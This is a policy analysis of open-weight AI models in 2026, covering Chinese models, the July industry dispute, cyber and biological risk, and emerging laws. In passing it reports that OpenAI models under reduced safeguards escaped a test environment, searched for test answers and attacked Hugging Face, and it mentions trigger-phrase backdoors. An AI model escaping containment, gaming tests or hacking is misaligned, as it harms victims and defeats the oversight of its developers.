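Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, said that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Some of the best examples of such research found faults in the Chinese models themselves. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes tests by CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, in which DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Because CAISI could download the weights, it could show that the bias was in the model and not just in a filter on DeepSeek's website. But a developer, or someone who tampers with its data, can train a model to misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase, and researchers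 can't reliably rule this out even with the weights. Nobody has published evidence that the Chinese state has done this.

Lower prices are easier to demonstrate. American models can cost up to 30 times more per token (a short piece of text) than Chinese ones, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). One reason is that any company with suitable servers can sell access to an open model, and this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Another is that state funds and subsidised computing power help leading Chinese developers operate at a large loss, so their next models may not be so cheap.

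A company can also run an open model itself, but it then has to pay for a server. Suppose a server costs $30,000 a month and a cloud provider charges $3 per million tokens for the same model. The server is cheaper only if the company uses more than 10 billion tokens a month.

Many companies care more about control than price. Oversea-Chinese Banking, a large Singaporean bank, had built about 30 internal tools on open models by August 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*. It used Google's Gemma to summarise documents, Alibaba's Qwen to help write code and DeepSeek to analyse market trends. Customers like open models partly because they can keep sensitive information on their own computers. The bank also said it could switch models when a better one appeared.

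Open models also give users access that nobody can take away. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Dawn reported that screening every user was so difficult that the company took both models offline, and according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic* they were unavailable for 18 days. The founder of a music start-up told Dawn that Fable was "almost like a drug", which he realised when he lost access to it.

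### Who uses open models

Estimates of how many people use open models differ enormously, because they count different things.

| What was counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% were of Chinese open-weight models and 36.5% of American ones |
| Tokens that Americans sent through OpenRouter, August 2026 | 60% went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese |
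| Businesses that pay for AI, among customers of the spending platform Ramp, July 2026 | 6.1% paid for services that provide open models |

The first row comes from the Manhattan Institute, the second from Uren and the third from Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). OpenRouter passes requests to hundreds of competing models, so it attracts developers who like to compare models. Ramp's customers are more typical of businesses in general, and most of them still buy from OpenAI and Anthropic.

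Closed developers can lose most of the traffic on a platform like OpenRouter and still keep most of the revenue if they charge much more per token. For example, if 60 of every 100 tokens go to open models and closed models cost ten times as much per token, open models account for only 13% of spending (60 out of 460). Neither OpenRouter nor Ramp can see what companies do with models they run on their own machines.

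In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report on American companies' reliance on Chinese open models. They spent seven months on it and obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. All three told the committees they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Anysphere had built its own coding model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The committees concluded that Chinese open models were already widely used in the American economy and that the United States had no open alternative at a competitive price and performance. The three companies' answers can explain why businesses choose these models, but three companies are too few to show how common the choice is.

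The committees' chairmen compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress eventually had to spend $5 billion to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing. A downloaded model works without any contact with its maker, and companies can replace it without removing physical equipment. Anysphere has already told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models. But a model's origin is easier to obscure than that of network equipment, because people can adapt and rename the model until its users no longer know where it came from.

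Uren found the committees "a bit handwavy" about the security risks, since any AI system could have faults that are hard to detect. DoorDash said it treated all of the models' output as untrusted. Uren worries more that American developers will lose the market, and he praised the committees' proposal for an American open-weight programme. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the programme would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training.

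### The dispute of July 2026

The argument over these models grew much louder on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that it scored 57 on an index combining about a dozen tests, three points behind the best closed American model. Moonshot did not publish the weights until 27 July, so nobody could download the model during the first 11 days of debate about it.

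Officials in Washington had been discussing restrictions before the announcement. On 15 July, *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) described weeks of rumours about White House action. One option was to declare the models a supply-chain risk, which would limit their use by companies that do business with the government. A complete ban would have been harder, because publishing a model may be protected speech under the American constitution.

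On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on Fable's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft. A Moonshot executive had denied distillation the day before, and several researchers doubted that Fable had been available long enough for Moonshot to distill it, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump that same day, asking him not to ban Chinese open models.

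Two days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared a letter signed by 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and deal with unlawful distillation through targeted rules.

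OpenAI and Google added their names over the weekend, although OpenAI had been warning officials about powerful open models only days before. By 28 July there were 77 signatories. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

Dario Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or hostile governments, because such users are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed keeping powerful chips from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

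Amodei and the signatories both opposed a ban and wanted targeted action on distillation, and Amodei accepted that open weights widen access, increase competition in at least some areas and give customers more control. They disagreed about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories wrote that "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to those of attackers, and that openness lets more people find and fix faults. Amodei thought it "at least as likely" that the opposite was true.

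This disagreement affects what governments should do. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable if defenders gain more than attackers from each release, because delaying a release leaves defenders less protected. If attackers gain more, the developer can no longer withdraw the weights by the time anyone has demonstrated the harm.

### Cybersecurity

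The signatories' best example is the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month. An AI agent uploaded a malicious dataset, used it to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 and finished in hours instead of days. The company also didn't have to send the attack data or the stolen credentials outside its own computers.

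On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when they escaped from the test environment and searched for the answers to the test. The attack therefore didn't depend on open weights, although the defence did.

But the defenders needed an open model mainly because the closed ones couldn't distinguish them from attackers. A closed developer could verify security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them. That would prevent the refusals, though a team would still have to send its stolen credentials to another company during a crisis. Hugging Face itself said that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

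Attackers use open models too. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to the House committees. They also cite an American developer's finding in September that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

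The R Street Institute, which favours openness, argues that withholding Mythos Preview achieved little. Within weeks, the security companies Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results from older open models by running several of them together on the same code. This is good reason to doubt that a company can keep an ability to itself for long. However, the companies were searching code in which Mythos had already found flaws, which is easier than searching code that may have none.

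Whether defenders gain overall probably depends on how quickly they can act. Suppose a software company publishes a fix and a hospital takes 30 days to install it. If attackers need 40 days to work out the flaw from the fix and exploit it, the hospital is safe. If an open model lets them do it in one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, even if the same model helped the software company write the fix faster. The Firefox attacks that Epoch AI produced with GLM-5.3 suggest this is already realistic. A company with its own engineers and servers, like Hugging Face, can gain a lot from an open model, but a hospital with an overworked IT department may face the attacks without getting the benefits.

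### Biology

Amodei's main example was biology, which the open letter doesn't mention. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

AI could speed up the defence as well, but that might not be enough. If it cut the time needed to produce a vaccine to 20 weeks, and an outbreak began with 100 infections and the total doubled every week, more than 100 million people would have caught the virus before the first dose was ready (100 × 2<sup>20</sup>). In a real pandemic, people would stay at home and wear masks, which would slow the spread. Still, a vaccine manufacturer has to test its product, make it and get it to people, while a software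 company can send a fix to a million computers overnight.

Biology also differs in who needs the model. Almost every organisation has computers to defend, so a company that gives a powerful model only to selected partners will leave most defenders out. Far fewer people develop vaccines, and a company could give many of them supervised access without publishing the weights. The defensive case for open weights is therefore weaker in biology, even if attackers have a smaller advantage than Amodei fears.

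He describes what a future model might do but gives no evidence that open models can do it now, which weakens his argument. An attacker would also need laboratory skills that a model may not be able to supply. He says rigorous tests before release should settle the question. Such tests could show whether a model gives dangerous help, but not whether defenders would gain more than attackers, since that also depends on how fast vaccine makers, hospitals and governments respond. As Amodei acknowledges, the tests would have to cover Chinese models to be effective, so China's government would have to agree.

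### Whether open weights spread power

The signatories argue that if a few companies control the best closed models, a failure at any one of them can affect everybody, and the gains from AI go to a small group. Publishing the weights does let more people adapt a model. Developers on Hugging Face have made 151,448 models from Alibaba's Qwen alone, according to the Manhattan Institute.

Running the largest models is harder. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so a company would need six chips just to hold the weights, even using high-end Nvidia chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each. Most small organisations will rent the model from a cloud company instead. They can choose between competing companies, which they often can't do with a closed model, but they still depend on somebody else's hardware.

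Hardly anyone can train such a model from scratch, and publishing the weights doesn't change that. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten AI 3.0, a government-funded model that was Japan's largest when it launched, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's main national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both countries can keep using these models indefinitely, but if they want a better base model next year, they will need DeepSeek or Alibaba to publish one. China's government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, and the Chinese developer Moonshot has already tightened its licence.

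Open weights protect people from losing a model they already use, which happened to Anthropic's customers in June. They do much less to spread control over what companies build next. They have also moved some of that control from American companies to Chinese ones, which increases competition but does not necessarily make power less concentrated.

They also do nothing about the concentration of power that worries Amodei most, in which a government uses AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He points out that the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

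### What each side stands to gain

Nearly everyone in this dispute would make money if their side won.

| Party | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Organised the letter | Sells the chips on which people run open models |
| Microsoft and, later, Amazon | Signed | Sell access to open models through their cloud services |
| Meta and Mistral | Signed | Publish open models of their own |
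| Venture capital firms | Several signed | Own shares in start-ups that want cheaper models |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed after the first version | Earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, but also publish some open ones |
| Anthropic | Did not sign; opposed a ban and asked for tests | Sells closed models, and would gain if Chinese rivals could no longer distil them |
| Moonshot | Published K3 and denied distilling Fable | Attracts customers with free weights, and charges large companies that resell the model |

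David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Compulsory tests could have some of that effect, because small developers would find them harder to afford. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. This would help most small developers, but not one that had built a powerful model.

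These interests don't make anyone's arguments wrong, but a statement is more informative when it could cost the speaker money. Amodei opposed a ban that, by his own account, would have protected American AI companies from competition. Nvidia and the other signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". OpenAI and Google sell closed models, so their signatures look significant too, but the letter didn't commit them to publishing anything.

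### Scheduled releases in exchange for legal protection

The leading American AI developers want to cooperate against security threats and distillation, but competition law makes this risky because companies can also use shared information to fix prices or keep out rivals. The developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a rule that would protect them from penalties for this kind of cooperation. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, has proposed that any company using the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

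American companies publish open models irregularly, so a start-up that builds on one can't know whether there will be another. The schedule is meant to fix that. The independent evaluation improves on letting companies judge their own models, and it would cover open models, which the Trump administration left out of its voluntary tests. But a company could decline the safe harbour and publish nothing, and one that had promised a model by a certain date would have a strong reason to hurry the evaluators.

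The hardest part is deciding when to publish. The Manhattan Institute accepts that the models must be good enough to beat Chinese ones, be safe to publish and not expose the companies' trade secrets, and that few may meet all three conditions. On cybersecurity tasks, the best Chinese open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. If American companies published each model a year after launching it, Chinese developers would already have offered an equally good one for 5 to 8 months, and few people would switch. To compete, the companies would have to publish within about six months, which would leave defenders less time to prepare.

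## What the law requires before release

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires developers to get government permission before publishing a model's weights. Existing laws mostly require developers to assess and document their models, publish some of the results and report serious incidents. China has proposed an export licence for the weights of its most advanced models, with a simpler procedure for open ones.

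A developer's duties depend largely on the size of the model and, in some places, on the company's revenue. Lawmakers usually measure size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

### Estimating training compute

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The model is dense, which means that it uses all of its parameters for every token. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore about

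6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The company can make this estimate before it buys any computing time, so it knows roughly which laws will apply. The estimate leaves out post-training, which some laws count.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The company's four core duties are to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but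 did not change these dates, according to ComplexDiscovery.

Developers of open-source models don't have to meet the first two duties. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the data summary, since the weights don't reveal the training data.

To qualify, a developer must let people use, modify and share the model, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. It doesn't have to publish the training code, so the EU's test is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition. But under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a developer loses the exemption if its licence requires large companies to get separate permission. The licences for Llama 4 and Kimi K3 both have such a condition, so probably neither model would qualify.

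The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the Commission can add smaller models to the category. The 400-billion-parameter model would use 3.6 times that much compute, passing the threshold after about 4.2 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. It can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. If it doesn't persuade the Commission, it must test the model (including by attacking it as an adversary would), reduce the systemic risks it finds, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if it publishes the model under Apache 2.0.

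The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is therefore €300 million.

People who adapt an open model rarely have to meet these requirements. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the model above, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A hospital that fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens would use about 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, one 50,000th of that amount.

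### How California's law changed

In 2024 California nearly adopted a much stricter law. SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a catastrophe, and let the state's attorney general sue them.

Supporters of open source objected that developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers, and feared that developers would be liable for what strangers did with modified versions. Wiener amended the bill to meet some of these objections. The shutdown duty would cover only copies the developer controlled, and anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning somebody else's model would become responsible for the result. Many opponents still thought the bill would discourage companies from publishing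 weights, because the original developer remained responsible for cheaper modifications.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Openness was not his stated reason. He then asked a group of experts for a new approach, and they published their final report in June 2025. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the bill that followed, SB 53, as "much narrower than its predecessor" and focused on transparency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the same shift away from liability in New York and Michigan, and attributed it partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

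This shift removed most of the conflict with open source. A developer can't recall weights after publishing them, but it can easily publish a safety report with them. SB 53 therefore doesn't need special rules for open models, and it doesn't include any.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law protects employees who report dangers. BillTrack50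 lists the maximum civil penalty as $1 million.

The 400-billion-parameter model reaches only 36% of California's threshold. Even if post-training doubled the total, the law would not apply.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, which she signed in March 2026. The changes replaced much of the text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They also removed a ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

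The final text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), uses California's thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

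By the day of release, every developer above the compute threshold must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. These can go in an ordinary model card. Because summaries are enough, a company can publish the weights first and a full evaluation report later, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open.

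The law treats publishing weights as deployment because it defines "deploy" to include letting others modify or copy a model. It exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities but does not exempt open models.

The revenue test could matter more to open developers, because a company that gives its models away is more likely to have low revenue. A start-up that has raised a lot of money but earns only $50 million a year could train a model with 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and publish the weights. It would have to say which languages the model supports and what it is for, but it wouldn't have to describe any safety tests. The law's main penalties also apply only to large developers. Yet a company that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model if it has made a mistake.

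New York also wrote a version of marginal risk into its definition. A developer can disregard the risk from information its model provides if people can get substantially similar information from a source that isn't a foundation model. So a company may compare its model with textbooks and websites, but it can't excuse dangerous instructions by showing that a rival's open model already gives them. This keeps each release from raising the baseline for the next. The exception covers only information, so it would not settle how to judge a model that can carry out a cyberattack itself.

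Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All developers above the compute threshold must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, so the embarrassment of a violation may deter it more than the fine.

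### China's draft export controls

China's government has encouraged companies to publish their weights, but in 2026 it began to consider limits. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss possible curbs on foreign access, up to a ban on public release. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal the legal scholar Chen Bing made in May. Basic open-source technology would require only registration, more advanced technology would face a security assessment and export controls, and the most sensitive technology would generally not be published.

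The draft that the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology released on 16 October is broadly similar. It would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. A developer would need a licence to export the weights or unpublished core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests, according to ChinaTalk (2026):

- The developer trained it with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.
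- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised measure.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) links the parameter test to training on "important data", which China regards as sensitive. ChinaTalk and Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, instead treat such data as a separate ground for control.

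The ranking test is the vaguest. The possible measures include overall performance, worldwide use, training efficiency and safety, and the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. A fairly weak model could need a licence because it was popular or unusually safe.

The ministries would exempt technology that is already public, and new open releases could get an "automatic licence". A ministry spokesperson described this as reporting an export and then going ahead immediately. Nobody has used such a procedure for technology before, and Colville notes that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs without a licence.

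But the draft would prohibit some exports, including AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying itself. An automatic licence would not cover these models. This could become the most important rule for open weights, since Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can already turn security fixes into working attacks.

The ministries gave the public a month to comment. In the meantime, exporters have had to register transfers of any listed technology since 16 October. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. The draft relies on existing trade law for its penalties, which can include fines and, in serious cases, prosecution.

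Colville thinks the government mainly wants to monitor open releases for now. But a licence that officials grant automatically today gives them a way to delay or refuse a release later. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, which a safety regulator would not want.

### Why the thresholds catch different models

Counting operations instead of parameters makes a big difference for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The table compares the 400-billion-parameter model with two others. Its entries for the Chinese rules show what would apply if a Chinese company had made the models.

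| | Dense model, 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | Mixture of experts, 2.4 trillion parameters (95 billion used per token), 15 trillion tokens | Dense model, 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Yes | No, unless the Commission adds it | Yes |
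| California and New York | No | No | Yes, with the full duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| China's draft licence | Only if it ranks in a top ten | Yes, because of its parameters | Yes, because of its compute |

The second model has six times as many parameters as the first but needs less than a quarter of the computing power to train. The EU would presume systemic risk only for the first model, even if the second were better at everything.

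These differences matter because many Chinese developers are short of chips and use this design. ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold but only a fifth of the American one. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, are over the 2-trillion-parameter threshold. Companies can also stay under any fixed threshold, for example by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

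A compute threshold is still useful because a developer can apply it before training begins. Capability tests are more relevant to a model's danger, but a developer can run them only after building the model.

### Federal practice in the United States

In the US, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, according to the official text (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence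 Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

Nobody outside the government can say whether the 400-billion-parameter model would be covered, because coverage doesn't depend on compute and the test is secret. The consequences are limited either way, because the order sets no penalty for staying out and its section on these models does not authorise any compulsory licence for developing or publishing one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss important models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

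Later in June, the administration showed that it had stronger powers when it issued an export control order that led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Dawn reported that OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer.

Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that members of Congress from both parties asked for the legal basis of the controls, and that a legal-technology company sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. The controls didn't strictly contradict the executive order, which says only that its own section creates no licensing power, but they meant that a developer could follow the voluntary procedure and still lose access to its customers.

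Both of these restrictions fell on closed models. An earlier rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. Cheung and Wang report that the Trump administration cancelled it two days before it was due to take effect. Exports of weights that anyone can download are hard to control, but exempting them means that a developer that couldn't get a licence could escape the rule by publishing its weights, which might be the more dangerous choice.

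The voluntary review has a similar gap, because it leaves out open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the review would focus on the most capable American models, and that open ones were not yet as good. That is a sensible reason to give open models less attention today, but an exemption based on how a company releases a model would still apply if an open model caught up. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the exemption is for American companies' models, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

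### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord on advanced AI. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use;
- set up an internal team to check that these controls work;
- hire an independent external auditor;
- give an independent committee of its board the job of reviewing the reports and making sure that problems are fixed.

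Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and does not settle who picks the auditors or what standards they should use, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. The companies agreed on some dates when they met officials on 3 December, CNA (2026) reported. They will form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by that same date.

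The accord doesn't require a company to wait for its auditor before releasing a model. It also doesn't apply to developers that didn't sign it, including the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open models.

State law could make some of these promises enforceable. California and New York both prohibit developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. A large company that falsely said its auditor had approved its controls might therefore have to pay a penalty, even though signing the accord was voluntary.

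### Bills before Congress

The accord's signatories wrote that turning its steps into law might eventually make sense. Several members of Congress want to do so sooner, but none of the main proposals had passed by 4 December.

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. Developers of the most capable models would have to publish risk plans, report incidents and let independent organisations review their work (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). No state or federal agency now has such a specific power. For open models, this power would be most useful before the developer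 publishes the weights.

The sponsors have disagreed about state laws. Their original package would have overridden state rules on how companies develop models for three years, including the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan has since been working on a version that would override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to it, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trump had already issued an executive order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

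Other bills go further. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require companies to be able to shut down their advanced systems. That would raise the same problem for open weights that forced Wiener to amend SB 1047. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would change release decisions more than any of the other proposals, because a regulator would make the final decision.

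Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January. Democrats will then control both chambers. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they may get some Republican help but still have to deal with a president who dislikes anything that could slow the industry.

### How voluntary practices become law

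Most of the legal duties began as voluntary practices at some developers. Researchers and companies were publishing model cards long before New York accepted them as transparency reports, and Anthropic and others wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. New York's legislators state in the act that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them gave the public consistent and sufficient information. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among regulators on requiring companies to adopt and publish such frameworks.

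Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice and follow it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code in 2024 and 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but it still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

A company that breaks its own voluntary framework may lose some trust, and under New York law a large developer will also risk a penalty. If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it will have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement would have been useful in 2025, when Anthropic and its critics disagreed about whether the company had kept an earlier promise to define its next safety level.

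But the law mostly leaves the content of the framework to the company. Suppose one developer promises not to publish weights if more than 10% of novices can complete a dangerous task with the model's help. Another promises only to "consider the results carefully". If both find that 20% of novices succeed and both publish anyway, the first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to make vaguer promises. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules on reporting and publication, which might help outsiders spot vague frameworks, but the act doesn't require it to set a maximum acceptable risk.

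Lawmakers have borrowed much less from responsible innovation and public deliberation. A developer may have to explain how it uses outside evaluators, but none of these laws requires it to ask the public whether to build a model or publish its weights.

### How much the public took part

Elected legislators passed the laws in the EU, California and New York, so voters had some indirect influence. Few ordinary people helped work out the details. California relied on its expert group, and New York's governor negotiated the final changes with legislators. Most participants in the EU's code were companies, academics and campaign groups that had volunteered. Anyone could comment on China's draft for a month, but the Commerce Ministry had met leading AI companies three months before publishing it.

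American federal policy has been the least open. The *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues reports that the White House sent its draft review framework to the leading AI companies for comment in July but did not publish it, so the public could not read it or respond. Obernolte and Trahan were more open with the first draft of their legislation, publishing it in June and asking workers, researchers, start-ups and the general public for comments. However, the draft was 269 pages long, and the people with time to read it are not a representative sample of the public.

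*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Neither result shows what people think the rules should be.

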